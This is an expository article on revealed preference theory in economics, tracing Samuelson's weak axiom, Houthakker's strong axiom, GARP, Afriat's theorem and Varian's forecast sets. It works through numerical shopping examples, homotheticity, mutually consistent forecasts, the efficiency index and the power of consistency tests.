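# Predicting unseen choices from revealed preferences

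## 1938 to 1950: Inferring preferences from choices

Revealed preference theory is the part of economics that infers what an agent prefers from what it chooses. The agent can be a person, a household or, in recent experiments, an AI model. The theory uses choice data, a finite record of what the agent chose and what else it could have chosen each time. People often collect such records to learn about choices that are not in them. A retailer that has seen a household shop at twenty sets of prices may want to know what the household will buy at a twenty-first. A finance ministry may want to know what households will buy if it changes a tax.

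Twenty purchases do not limit what an agent might buy next unless the agent's choices are consistent in some way. Theorists therefore assume a consistency condition, called an axiom, and work out which new choices would violate it. The two oldest axioms date from 1938 and 1950.

### Samuelson's proposal

Paul Samuelson, then a graduate student at Harvard, made the original proposal in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). Economists had long explained purchases by utility, a number for the satisfaction a bundle of goods gives. Samuelson begins by describing the assumptions about utility that economists had given up. They first dropped the assumption that marginal utility (the extra utility from one more unit of a good) follows a straight line, then the assumption that the utility of one good does not depend on the others, and then the claim that anyone could measure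 utility. By the 1930s they worked instead with indifference curves, which join bundles that a consumer likes equally well. The slope of the curve gives the rate at which the consumer would swap one good for another.

Samuelson thought the criticism that had disposed of utility also applied to indifference curves. People can't learn the slope of an indifference curve by introspection any better than they can learn a quantity of utility. Economists usually justified their assumptions about the slopes by the plausible market demand they led to, so it was circular to use the slopes to explain demand.

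Samuelson therefore started from purchases. He wrote that the theory could rest on three postulates, as Stanley Wong notes in his work on its foundations. The lasting idea was that a consumer who buys one bundle when they could afford another will not, in a different situation, buy the second when they could afford the first. In *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948), Samuelson described the consumer as a guinea-pig whose market behaviour reveals a preference pattern, "if there is such a consistent pattern". The same article credits Ian Little of Oxford with a proof that, for two goods, enough well-chosen observations trace out the equivalent of an indifference curve. At least for two goods, then, what Samuelson had declined to assume in 1938 could be derived from choices.

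Historians and philosophers disagree about Samuelson's aims. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, presents the 1938 paper as an attempt to rid economics of utility and preference. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews Samuelson's work from 1936 to 1940 and finds that he advocated ordinal utility (utility that only ranks bundles) from about mid-1938. The deductions below hold on either reading.

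### Budgets and the weak axiom

A budget is the set of bundles an agent can afford at given prices and total spending. If a loaf of bread costs 2, a bottle of milk costs 1 and a shopper has 10 to spend, the budget contains every combination of $b$ loaves and $m$ bottles with $2b + m \le 10$.

Bundle x is revealed preferred to bundle y if the agent chose x when y was affordable. Suppose the shopper buys 4 loaves and 2 bottles for 10. The shopper could have bought 2 loaves and 4 bottles for 8, so the first bundle is revealed preferred to the second.

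In *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) say that if an agent buys $x^t$ at prices $p^t$, then $x^t$ is revealed preferred to $y$ when $p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot y$, and strictly revealed preferred when the inequality is strict. If more is better, a strict inequality rules out a tie between $x^t$ and $y$, because the agent could have bought $y$ and a little more with the same money.

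Some assumption of that kind is unavoidable. A utility function rationalises choice data if every observed choice maximises it over the available options. A function that gives every bundle the same number therefore rationalises any data, so a record of purchases can contradict the theory only if the theory rules out such universal indifference.

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) is the condition that two different bundles are never each revealed preferred to the other. Suppose the prices in the example swap, so that bread costs 1 and milk 2, and the shopper now spends 10 on 2 loaves and 4 bottles. The old bundle of 4 loaves and 2 bottles would have cost 8, so each bundle is now revealed preferred to the other, which violates WARP.

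### From pairs to chains

WARP compares two bundles at a time. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in *Revealed Preference and the Utility Function* (1950) why this is insufficient. Samuelson's versions of the theory could determine whether a utility function of the customary type describes a consumer's preferences only with two commodities, a case Houthakker called unrealistic. With three goods, every pair of purchases can satisfy WARP even when the purchases together form a preference cycle.

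For example, a shopper might spend 8 on each of three bundles made up from bread, milk and eggs. Bundle A is 2 units of milk and 1 of eggs, bundle B is 2 of bread and 1 of milk, and bundle C is 1 of bread and 2 of eggs.

| Prices of bread, milk, eggs | Bundle bought | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | A | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 2, 4, 1 | B | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 4, 1, 2 | C | 4 | 9 | 8 |

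The shopper bought A when B was affordable, B when C was affordable, and C when A was affordable. No pair of these choices violates WARP. When the shopper bought B, for instance, A cost 9 and was unaffordable. But no utility function can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

Houthakker's generalisation, the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), forbids cycles of any length among different bundles. It adds transitivity to WARP, the principle that if x is preferred to y and y to z, then x is preferred to z. With two goods, any data that satisfy WARP also satisfy SARP. According to *Transitivity of preferences*, a later paper on when the two axioms differ, Rose first stated this result formally in 1958.

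SARP is slightly too strict because it does not allow for ties. Suppose bread and milk each cost 1, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys 4 loaves and 6 bottles one week, then 6 loaves and 4 bottles the next. Each bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other, so the purchases violate WARP and SARP, even though the shopper may like the two equally. The generalised axiom, GARP, allows such ties and forbids only revealed preference cycles that contain a strict step. The shopper in the earlier example who bought the more expensive mix at both sets of prices does violate GARP, because the other bundle would have left 2 unspent each time. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, explain that SARP rules out indifference curves with flat stretches, while GARP allows them. GARP is also the condition in Afriat's theorem, the later result that forecasting from finite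 data relies on.

### Three options and a fourth

An example without prices shows most easily how an axiom leads to a prediction. Suppose an agent who is never indifferent picks a from a menu of a and b, and picks b from a menu of b and c. The agent has never faced a menu of a and c. Picking c from that menu would create a cycle, with a chosen over b, b over c, and c over a. SARP rules out such cycles, so the predicted choice is a. WARP alone does not give this prediction, because picking c would not reverse any earlier choice between the same two options.

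Counting rankings gives the same result. Three options have six possible strict rankings. Choosing a over b leaves three of them, and also choosing b over c leaves one.

If we add an option d that the agent has never encountered, there are 24 strict rankings of the four options. The two observed choices leave four of these: d can rank above a, between a and b, between b and c, or below c. The observed choices therefore don't determine whether the agent would choose a or d. Although a beats d in three of the four remaining rankings, the odds that the agent would choose a aren't necessarily three to one, because the count reflects only the number of positions d can take, not how likely each one is. If d is a large sum of money and the other options are sandwiches, the agent would probably choose d.

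The data still narrow the prediction when d is added. An agent who chose a over b and b over c cannot consistently choose b or c from a menu of all four options, so only a and d remain possible.

That last deduction uses the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing other options does not change the ranking of two options. In models where choice is partly random, the principle is that such changes do not affect the two options' relative odds of being chosen. For an agent who picks one option from each menu, Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, define the principle to mean that if the agent chooses an option from a large menu, it also chooses that option from any smaller menu taken from it that still includes the option.

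Their example of a violation is a person who chooses a from a, b and c, but b from a and b. This person takes a if offered all three at once, but takes b if offered c first and then, after turning it down, a choice between a and b. A forecaster who knows the three options but not how they will be offered cannot predict the choice. The similarly named independence axiom is a separate condition about mixtures of lotteries.

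Rubinstein and Salant also note that, for such single choices, this principle is equivalent to the weak axiom and holds exactly when some preference relation rationalises the choices. The weak axiom is enough here, though it was too weak for Houthakker, because Rubinstein and Salant suppose that the observer sees a choice from every possible menu, including the menu of a, b and c alone. An agent whose choices between pairs run in a circle must choose something from that menu, and whichever option it chooses, it picks one of the other two over that option when offered just the pair, which reveals a reversal. A shopper's budget always contains countless bundles, never just three, so a cycle can persist without any direct reversal.

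### Testing, recovering and forecasting

Discussions of revealed preference often conflate three tasks that can give quite different results on the same data. The first is testing whether the data satisfy an axiom, the second is recovering the preferences that could explain the data, and the third is forecasting what the agent would choose from a budget or menu it has not yet faced.

A single purchase passes every test because there is no other choice for it to contradict, but it reveals very little about preferences. Crawford and De Rock stress that recovery normally yields a set of possible preferences. For a given bundle, the data give an inner and an outer bound, and every indifference curve through the bundle that fits the data lies between them. These bounds can be far apart with one observation, and they converge as data on prices and quantities become dense.

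A forecast is also a set of possible choices. Suppose the only observation is that the earlier shopper bought 4 loaves and 2 bottles when bread cost 2 and milk 1. The prices then swap, and the shopper again spends 10. The old bundle now costs only 8, so choosing anything that was affordable before would contradict the first purchase. This rules out every bundle on the new budget line with 3⅓ loaves or fewer, leaving the two-thirds of the line with more than 3⅓ and up to 10 loaves. The forecast set consists of all choices on a new budget that satisfy the axioms when added to the data. More observations can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

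Many applied economists instead want a point forecast, which is a single predicted bundle. Beck quotes Bernheim and Rangel's description of the usual method, in which the analyst picks a family of utility functions with a few parameters, estimates the parameters from the observed choices, and then finds the bundle that maximises the fitted function on the new menu. The forecast is precise, but much of that precision comes from the choice of family. Two analysts who pick different families can both fit the shopper's one purchase perfectly and still predict different bundles within the permitted two-thirds, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either prediction.

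Neither Samuelson nor Houthakker faced this gap, because their observer had no unseen choices to predict. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) point out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed the observer can see the consumer's entire demand function, that is, the choice at every combination of prices and spending.

### What has to stay the same

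Every forecast of this kind assumes that preferences stay fixed between the observed choices and the new one, which choice data cannot guarantee. The shopper who switched from mostly bread to mostly milk may have been inconsistent, or may have had a baby between the two trips, and the record of prices and quantities would be the same in both cases. Tastes can also change after a series of perfectly consistent choices. Blundell (2005) argues in *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?* that revealed preference tests can describe changing tastes. That helps with past changes, but a forecaster would still need some view of how tastes will change next.

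Even when preferences are fixed, a forecast's accuracy depends on where the analyst tests it. The analyst can test a model on held-out choices, which come from the same kind of task but were not used to fit the model, or in a new domain, where the options, format or population differ from those used to fit it. Success on held-out choices is weaker evidence about how the model will do in a new domain than it may seem.

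A rule can predict choices correctly without capturing the preferences behind them, as an example from Rubinstein and Salant shows. A decision maker who always takes the top file, ignoring the contents, receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile and picks A. An observer wrongly concludes that the decision maker prefers A. Suppose the observer collects a hundred such choices, all from alphabetical piles, and fits the rule that candidates earlier in the alphabet are better. The rule will predict every held-out choice correctly. But if the piles are turned upside down, it will get every choice wrong, even though the decision maker hasn't changed.

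Mistaken beliefs can also make choices a misleading guide to preferences. Beck retells a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will probably mispredict Sam's next meal. In another of Thoma's cases, a woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her preferences seem to reverse if the options are described only as coffee and tea.

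Her choices become consistent if the analyst describes the options more finely, as coffee on a relaxed day and tea before an important meeting. But this makes prediction harder, because coffee on a day with a dentist's appointment is then a new option, like d, and the analyst cannot tell from her past choices where it ranks.

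## 1967 to 1982: Forecasting from a finite set of choices

Samuelson and Houthakker had assumed a complete demand function, but real data are a finite list of purchases. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem that shows how to tell whether any sensible utility function could have produced such a list and, if so, how to construct one. In 1982 Hal Varian worked out what such a list implies about a purchase that is not on it.

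### Afriat's theorem

Suppose an agent has made $n$ purchases, and let $x_i$ be the bundle it bought at prices $p_i$. In *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003) state the theorem as an equivalence between four conditions.

1. Some utility function rationalises the purchases, and under this function every bundle has a better one close by.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers $U_1, \dots, U_n$ and positive numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ such that, for every pair of purchases $i$ and $j$,
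$$U_i \le U_j + \lambda_j \, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j).$$
4. A continuous, concave utility function that rises with the amount of every good rationalises the purchases.

The requirement of a better bundle close by rules out universal indifference.

The inequalities in the third condition are known as the Afriat inequalities. $U_i$ is the utility of bundle $i$, and $\lambda_j$ is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought at the time of purchase $j$. The term $p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j)$ is how much more bundle $i$ cost than bundle $j$ at that time. The utility of bundle $i$ can exceed that of bundle $j$ by at most this extra cost multiplied by $\lambda_j$. If bundle $i$ was cheaper, the extra cost is negative, so bundle $i$ must have lower utility. This makes sense because the agent could have bought bundle $i$ and had money left over, but chose bundle $j$.

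Take the earlier shopper who violated GARP by twice spending 10 on one bundle when the other cost 8. The inequalities are then

$$U_2 \le U_1 - 2\lambda_1 \quad \text{and} \quad U_1 \le U_2 - 2\lambda_2.$$

The first requires $U_2$ to be less than $U_1$ and the second requires the opposite, so no solution exists. Longer violations of GARP also rule out a solution, because the utility numbers can never rise along a revealed preference cycle and must fall at the strict step, yet the cycle ends at the number where it began.

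Proving that GARP guarantees a solution is harder. Fostel and her co-authors give a short argument for data without ties, where no other bundle in the list costs exactly as much as the one bought at the same prices. Some purchase must then be revealed preferred to none of the others. Otherwise one could keep moving from each purchase to another that it is revealed preferred to until a purchase came up twice, forming a cycle, which GARP rules out. If the inequalities have a solution for the other purchases, this one can be added by giving it a utility number low enough to respect the limits they place on it. Every other bundle cost more at its prices, so a large enough $\lambda$ for this purchase satisfies the remaining inequalities. Starting from one purchase and adding the others in this way gives a solution for the whole list.

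Afriat's proof was correct for this case. Varian and the economist Erwin Diewert later gave proofs that also cover ties, and Varian's also allows a faster check. The number of possible cycles grows exponentially with the number of purchases, so checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical. Varian's procedure first works out which bundles are revealed preferred to which, directly or through a chain, and then looks for contradictions between pairs. Fostel and colleagues explain that the number of steps grows only with the cube of the number of purchases.

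### Several utility functions for two purchases

A solution to the inequalities leads directly to a utility function:

$$U(x) = \min_j \; \{\, U_j + \lambda_j \, p_j \cdot (x - x_j) \,\}.$$

Each purchase contributes one linear piece, and the utility of a bundle is the lowest value of any piece at that bundle. At a purchased bundle $x_i$, piece $i$ equals $U_i$ and the Afriat inequalities ensure that no other piece is lower, so $U(x_i) = U_i$. Any other bundle that the agent could afford at the time cost no more than $x_i$, so piece $i$ is at most $U_i$ there, and the bundle's utility is too. Every purchase therefore maximises this function over what was affordable.

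Consider a second shopper, who is consistent. Write bundles with loaves first and bottles second, and treat both goods as divisible. At prices (1, 2) this shopper buys (6, 2), and at prices (2, 1) buys (2, 6), spending 10 each time. Each bundle would have cost 14 at the other's prices, so neither is revealed preferred to the other. The Afriat inequalities are

$$U_1 \le U_2 + 4\lambda_2 \quad \text{and} \quad U_2 \le U_1 + 4\lambda_1.$$

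These are easy to satisfy. Let both $\lambda$s equal 1, and write $b$ for loaves and $m$ for bottles. Three of the possible solutions give different functions, and each function gives a different forecast for a new trip on which bread and milk both cost 1 and the shopper spends 8.

| $U_1$ | $U_2$ | Utility function | Forecast at prices (1, 1), spending 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $\min(b + 2m,\; 2b + m)$ | (4, 4) |
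| 10 | 14 | $\min(b + 2m,\; 2b + m + 4)$ | (2, 6) |
| 14 | 10 | $\min(b + 2m + 4,\; 2b + m)$ | (6, 2) |

All three functions fit the two purchases perfectly, but they differ on which purchase the shopper preferred, and one predicts three times as many loaves as another. Fostel and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a function built this way. If each purchased bundle was unaffordable at the prices and budget of every other purchase, as here, the inequalities have solutions that rank the purchases in every possible order.

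The sharp corners in these functions are also not evidence about the shopper, because a smooth utility function fits the same purchases. Dziewulski and colleagues report that such a function exists whenever the purchases satisfy SARP and the shopper never bought the same bundle at two different sets of prices, and both conditions hold here.

### What straight budget lines hide

The functions in the table are concave, meaning the utility of an average of two bundles is never below the average of their utilities. Afriat's theorem guarantees that if any function of the kind in its first condition fits the purchases, a concave one does too, so no finite list of purchases at fixed prices can refute concavity.

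People never reveal some of their tastes when they choose from a straight budget line. Suppose one drinker cares only about the larger of two quantities, wine or beer, while another treats the drinks as perfect substitutes and cares only about the total. Only the second drinker's utility function is concave, but on any straight budget line both can maximise utility by spending everything on whichever drink is cheaper. An observer who sees only such purchases cannot tell the two drinkers apart.

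*Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets* (Forges and Minelli, 2006) extends the theorem to budgets with curved boundaries and shows that concavity can be tested on them. When a budget bulges outwards, the test replaces its boundary with the straight line that touches it at the chosen bundle. A concave utility function can rationalise the choices only if they satisfy GARP on these straightened budgets as well.

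For example, suppose a farmer's land can yield amounts $y$ and $z$ of two crops as long as $y^2 + z^2 \le 25$, and the farmer grows (3, 4). Better land then raises the limit to 29, and the farmer grows (5, 2). The first choice lies strictly inside the new limit, while (5, 2) was not possible on the original land, so the choices satisfy GARP and some utility function rationalises them. But the line that touches the first boundary at (3, 4) is $3y + 4z = 25$, and (5, 2) lies below it, since $15 + 8 = 23$. A concave function with its maximum at (3, 4) on the first budget must therefore give (5, 2) a lower utility. The farmer chose (5, 2) when (3, 4) was also available, which requires (5, 2) to have at least as high a utility, so no concave function fits both choices.

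A sensible shopper can violate GARP when goods come only in whole units. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a shopper with 3 to spend buys one loaf of bread when bread costs 3 and milk costs 2, and one bottle of milk when the prices are reversed. These choices violate GARP because the other item was cheaper each time. But the shopper can afford only one item either way, so a person who simply wants as many items as possible could make both choices. Polisson and Quah showed that such violations cannot arise if the shopper can spend the change on some divisible good, even one that the observer does not see.

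### Varian's three questions

Varian's 1982 article covered testing data, recovering preferences and forecasting choices, which he called consistency, recoverability and extrapolation. Adams (2013), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, restates these three problems for applied work. GARP is the test for consistency. For recoverability and extrapolation, Varian described all the preferences and choices that fit the data.

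For recoverability, he put bounds on the indifference curve through a given bundle. Suppose the consistent shopper has the bundle (6, 2), which cost 10 at prices (1, 2). Every bundle that cost less than 10 at those prices is worse. A shopper who had to give up one loaf would need at least half a bottle of milk in return, because 5 loaves and 2.5 bottles also cost 10. The two purchases set no upper limit on the compensation, because the shopper might value the sixth loaf so much that no amount of milk would make up for it.

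Suppose the shopper now makes a third purchase, of (4, 4) at prices (1, 1). Both (4, 4) and (6, 2) cost 8 at these prices, so (4, 4) is revealed preferred to (6, 2). A concave utility function then rates the midpoint between them, (5, 3), at least as highly as (6, 2). One bottle is therefore enough to make up for the lost loaf, and the compensation needed is between half a bottle and one bottle. Varian's method repeats this reasoning along the whole curve.

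Varian used the forecast set, which contains the bundles an agent could choose next without violating GARP, given their past choices. For each bundle in the set, at least one well-behaved utility function explains both that choice and everything the agent has already bought.

### A forecast from two purchases

The shopper's first two purchases were (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 6) at prices (2, 1). Both goods now cost 1, and the shopper buys $q$ loaves.

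If the shopper spends 8, both old bundles are just affordable. Whatever the shopper buys is then revealed preferred to both, and it must not be a bundle the shopper has already turned down for either. Buying 7 loaves and 1 bottle would break this rule, because that bundle would have cost only 9 at prices (1, 2), when the shopper spent 10 on (6, 2) instead.

A new bundle of $q$ loaves and $8 - q$ bottles would have cost $16 - q$ at the first prices, which is less than 10 if $q$ is above 6. At the second prices it would have cost $8 + q$, which is less than 10 if $q$ is below 2. GARP therefore permits any $q$ from 2 to 6, which is half the budget line. The three utility functions in the table above predicted 2, 4 and 6 loaves, which include both ends of the permitted range.

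With 9 to spend, the shopper could buy either old bundle and have money left over, so the new choice is strictly revealed preferred to both. GARP therefore rules out any new bundle that the shopper could have afforded when choosing either old one, even if it would have used the whole budget. The bundle (8, 1) would have cost exactly 10 at the first prices, and (1, 8) exactly 10 at the second, so GARP permits only values of $q$ strictly between 1 and 8, or about 78% of the budget line.

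At some other levels of spending, GARP excludes nothing, so the two purchases do not help predict the new choice. With 7 to spend, the shopper cannot afford either old bundle, so the new choice does not reveal a preference over them and cannot contradict the old choices. With 12 to spend, the shopper can easily afford both, but every bundle that costs 12 at the new prices would have cost more than 10 at either set of old prices, so the shopper has never turned any of them down.

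In this example GARP restricts the forecast only if spending is between 8 and 10, and at 10 it excludes just the two ends of the budget line. The restriction is tightest at 8, where the old bundles are exactly affordable, and disappears at any lower spending, even if nothing about the shopper changes. Revealed preference forecasts depend on where budget lines cross, so a forecaster who cannot choose the budgets may have data on many purchases, few of which help predict the new one.

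### What homotheticity adds

To predict purchases at every level of spending, a forecaster has to assume something about how purchases change with spending. A common assumption is that preferences are homothetic, which means that at given prices, the quantity bought of each good is proportional to total spending. A homothetic shopper who buys (6, 2) with 10 to spend would buy (9, 3) at the same prices with 15 to spend.

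This effectively adds purchases that nobody observed. Suppose the new prices are (1, 1) and the shopper spends 12. The observed bundle (6, 2) costs 8 at these prices, but scaling it by 1.5 gives (9, 3), which costs 12. If we treat (9, 3) as what the shopper would have bought with 15 to spend at prices (1, 2), the argument from the previous example applies again. A new bundle with more than 9 loaves would have cost less than 15 at prices (1, 2), so buying it now would be inconsistent. The other purchase scales to (3, 9) and rules out fewer than 3 loaves.

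The same calculation works for any amount of spending. The share of money going on bread must lie between 1/4 and 3/4.

| Spending at prices (1, 1) | Loaves that GARP permits | Loaves permitted if preferences are also homothetic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 to 7 | 1.75 to 5.25 |
| 8 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| 9 | strictly between 1 and 8 | 2.25 to 6.75 |
| 12 | 0 to 12 | 3 to 9 |

The assumption makes no difference at 8, because the scaled bundles there are the same as the real ones. At every other value, some or all of the restriction comes from the assumption.

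Klemashev and Shananin (2015), in *Positively-homogeneous Konüs-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting*, set out the general form of this reasoning. Purchases are consistent with a homothetic utility function exactly when they would satisfy GARP however one rescaled each bundle. The corresponding condition is the homothetic axiom of revealed preference, or HARP. For two purchases it requires

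$$(p_1 \cdot x_2)(p_2 \cdot x_1) \ge (p_1 \cdot x_1)(p_2 \cdot x_2),$$

and for longer cycles it requires the same of the longer products. The two purchases in the example pass easily, because $14 \times 14 = 196$ and $10 \times 10 = 100$.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that the shopper is homothetic. The shopper spent 10 on both trips, and each set of prices appears only once, so the data don't show how purchases change when only spending changes. The second utility function in the earlier table fits both purchases and is not homothetic. With 4 to spend at prices (1, 1), a shopper with that function buys only milk, which homotheticity rules out. The narrower forecast depends on the assumption of homotheticity, and if that assumption is wrong, the forecast can exclude the bundle the shopper would buy.

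The assumption of homotheticity is often wrong for real households, which tend to spend a smaller share of their money on food as they get richer. A longer list of purchases can expose the error. Klemashev and Shananin applied HARP to Hungarian data from 1975 to 1984 on 196 goods, which trade experts had sorted into 11 groups. The data for all the goods together satisfied HARP, but only two of the groups did when tested separately. It is still tempting to assume homotheticity because GARP alone often excluded nothing in the same data.

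### Forecasts that must agree with one another

So far the shopper has faced one new budget at a time. A finance ministry comparing two tax reforms needs forecasts for both. If it computes a forecast set for each reform separately and picks a bundle from each, the two bundles can be inconsistent with each other even if each is consistent with the shopper's past choices.

Suppose one reform leads to prices of (1, 1) and the other to prices of (1.1, 0.9), and the shopper will spend 8 in either case. Under the first reform, GARP permits the forecast (3, 5), because 3 loaves is between 2 and 6. Under the second, it permits any bundle with more than about 1.43 loaves, including (5, 2.78). Together, however, these two forecasts violate GARP. At prices (1, 1), the bundle (5, 2.78) costs 7.78, so a shopper who buys (3, 5) for 8 strictly prefers it to (5, 2.78). At prices (1.1, 0.9), the bundle (3,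 5) costs 7.80, so a shopper who buys (5, 2.78) for 8 strictly prefers that one. No single shopper with stable preferences could make both choices. The forecasts would also mean that the shopper buys more bread when bread becomes more expensive and milk becomes cheaper, even though the shopper could still afford the original bundle.

According to Adams, nobody had pointed out before the 2013 thesis that revealed preference forecasts must agree with one another as well as with past choices. Adams (2019), in *Mutually Consistent Revealed Preference Demand Predictions*, develops the argument and a way to compute forecasts that do agree. For every bundle in one budget's forecast set, there are bundles on the other new budgets that are jointly consistent with it. In the example, a forecaster who predicts (3, 5) under the first reform can still predict any amount of bread between about 1.43 and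 4 loaves under the second. A simple way to find such combinations is to add the first forecast to the data as if it were a real purchase, then work out the next forecast set.

Separate forecasts can contradict each other only when the new budgets cross. If the ministry changes one price and the shopper's total spending stays the same, the budgets do not cross, because one lies inside the other except at the bundles with none of the good whose price changed. The two budgets above cross at (4, 4), and the inconsistent forecasts are a bundle to the left of that point under the first reform and a bundle to the right of it under the second.

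Crossing budgets also make the calculation harder. A forecast set for one budget is convex, meaning that any average of two permitted bundles is also permitted, so linear programming can search it quickly. The set of jointly consistent forecasts for crossing budgets may not be convex. In the example, a forecast of 2 loaves under the first reform and 3 under the second is consistent, and so is a forecast of 5 and 7. Their average, 3.5 and 5, violates GARP, so the ministry could get an inconsistent forecast by averaging two consistent ones.

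Adams handles this with mixed integer programming, a method for problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each pair of bundles, the program includes a variable that equals 1 if the first is revealed preferred to the second and 0 otherwise. One set of constraints forces the variable to be 1 whenever the agent could have afforded the second bundle when buying the first. Another ensures that if A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, then A is revealed preferred to C. A third imposes GARP. For the bundles (3, 5) and (5, 2.78), the first set makes both variables equal 1. GARP then requires each bundle to cost at least 8 at the other's prices, but both cost less, so the constraints rule out the pair.

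To try the method on real data, Adams used the UK Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999, restricted to households with a car and at least one child. Spending fell into three categories: food, services and other nondurable goods. Adams estimated these households' average purchases in each year at a chosen level of income. The chosen levels made the budgets cross often, which lets revealed preference place more restrictions on choices. Of all the blocks of seven consecutive years, only 1981 to 1987 produced estimates that satisfied GARP. The 1975 to 1981 block failed, for example, because the estimated bundles for 1975 and 1981 were each affordable on the other year's budget with money left over.

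Sampling error alone could have caused these failures, because the bundles are statistical estimates, so the failures do not show that British families were irrational. Adams's program therefore searched for the smallest changes to the household weights that would make the estimates satisfy GARP together. For 1975 to 1981, the corrected estimates were close to the originals in every year except 1980 and 1981. Most blocks took less than a second to correct, and all 25 years together took about a minute. An alternative method, which starts by listing every consistent pattern of choices, needed 10 to 25 minutes just to list the patterns for a seven-year block, because each block had more than five million.

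Inconsistent forecasts would also make estimates of how much the reforms help or harm people unreliable. Economists often measure the effect of a price change on welfare by moving from the old prices to the new ones in small steps and adding up the gains and losses. The order in which the prices change should not affect the total if the forecasts along the way satisfy GARP, but Adams notes that it can if they violate it. The ministry might then get different figures for the same reform depending on whether it changed the price of bread or milk first.

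### Choices that are almost consistent

All of these methods need past purchases that satisfy GARP. If the purchases violate it, the forecast set is empty for every new budget, because adding another purchase cannot remove an existing cycle. A shopper who made one careless choice in a hundred would therefore be as unpredictable with these methods as one who chose at random.

As a remedy, Afriat proposed in 1973 to measure how far the data are from consistency, using what is now usually called the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. It is the largest fraction, up to 1, by which all budgets can be multiplied so that no violation of GARP remains. When the budgets shrink, a purchase counts as revealed preferred to another bundle only if that bundle was cheaper by a certain margin. Data that satisfy GARP have a CCEI of 1.

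The inconsistent shopper bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), spending 10 each time. The other bundle cost 8 on both occasions. If both budgets are cut to 90%, or 9, the other bundle still costs less than the budget, so each bundle still appears strictly better than the other. At 80%, each budget is 8 and the other bundle is only just affordable, so neither preference is strict, and GARP allows the shopper to like the two equally. Any fraction above 0.8 leaves a violation, so the CCEI is 0.8. One interpretation is that the shopper could have bought a bundle at least as good for 20% less money.

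The index measures how much budgets must be cut to break a cycle, which depends on the preference that the smallest cut would remove. Suppose the other bundle had cost 8 on one occasion and 9.50 on the other. Cutting the budgets by slightly more than 5% would remove the second preference and break the cycle, so the CCEI would be 0.95. The first choice would look just as wasteful as before, but it would no longer affect the index.

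A forecaster can use the same adjustment to get a forecast from inconsistent data. Klemashev and Shananin define forecast sets that require only this weaker version of GARP, and Adams shows how to build it into the program for joint forecasts. For the inconsistent shopper, the forecast set is no longer empty if every budget, including the new one, is scaled to 80%. But the adjusted forecast rules out very little. At prices (1, 1), the two purchases now restrict the shopper's choice only if spending is between 7.50 and 8. Even at 7.50, where the restriction is tightest, they rule out only bundles with less than half a loaf or more than 7 loaves.

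## From 1987: How much such forecasts rule out

In the earlier examples, the forecast set often covered an entire new budget line, even though the shopper's past purchases satisfied GARP. The GARP test can also rule out nothing. Suppose a household's spending rises every year while relative prices barely move, so that each year's budget line lies wholly outside the last. Each year the household can afford every bundle it bought before, but none that it buys later. Later bundles can therefore be revealed preferred to earlier ones, but not the reverse, so no cycle can form and GARP holds whatever the household buys.

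The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, point out that a test on budgets that never cross has no power, and a test on budgets that meet only at their ends has hardly more. A consumer who passes may be consistent, or may be inconsistent in ways that the budgets could not reveal. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, stress that the test cannot distinguish between the two.

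### Bronars's random shopper

Calculating power requires an assumption about how an inconsistent consumer would behave. In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, Bronars (1987) used a model from the economist Gary Becker, in which the consumer spends the whole budget but is equally likely to choose any point on the budget line. The analyst keeps the real prices and spending, draws a random bundle for each budget, checks whether the resulting list of bundles violates GARP, and repeats this many times. The power of the test is the share of lists that violate GARP.

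The shopper in the earlier examples spent 10 at prices (1, 2) and 10 at prices (2, 1). A violation of GARP requires the first bundle to cost less than 10 at the second prices and the second bundle to cost less than 10 at the first. Each condition holds on one third of its budget line, so a shopper who has no preferences and chooses at random violates GARP one time in nine and looks rational the other eight.

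Experimenters can rule out much more by offering more budgets that cross. Andreoni and colleagues compared two experiments. In one, subjects divided money between themselves and another person at various exchange rates. In the other, they chose gambles, trading a larger prize against a better chance of winning it. Random choices violated GARP in 75% of simulations of the first experiment and 91% of the second, while only 9% and 44% of the real subjects violated it. The average CCEI for random choices was 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.82 in the second, so a CCEI of 0.85 may seem nearly rational but be no better than chance.

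People don't shop this randomly, and Bronars offered two less extreme versions, one of which scatters the random choices around the shares of money that people actually spent on each good. With that version, power fell to 44% in the money-sharing experiment but only to 86% in the gambling experiment.

How much a GARP test rules out depends on whether the budgets cross near the bundles people buy. Andreoni and colleagues illustrate this with two subjects who each choose from the same two budgets without violating GARP. They then create hypothetical subjects by pairing one person's choice on the first budget with either person's choice on the second. Either a quarter or none of these hypothetical subjects violate GARP, depending on where the original choices lie. Bronars's method gives a violation rate of about 12% in both cases because it ignores the original choices.

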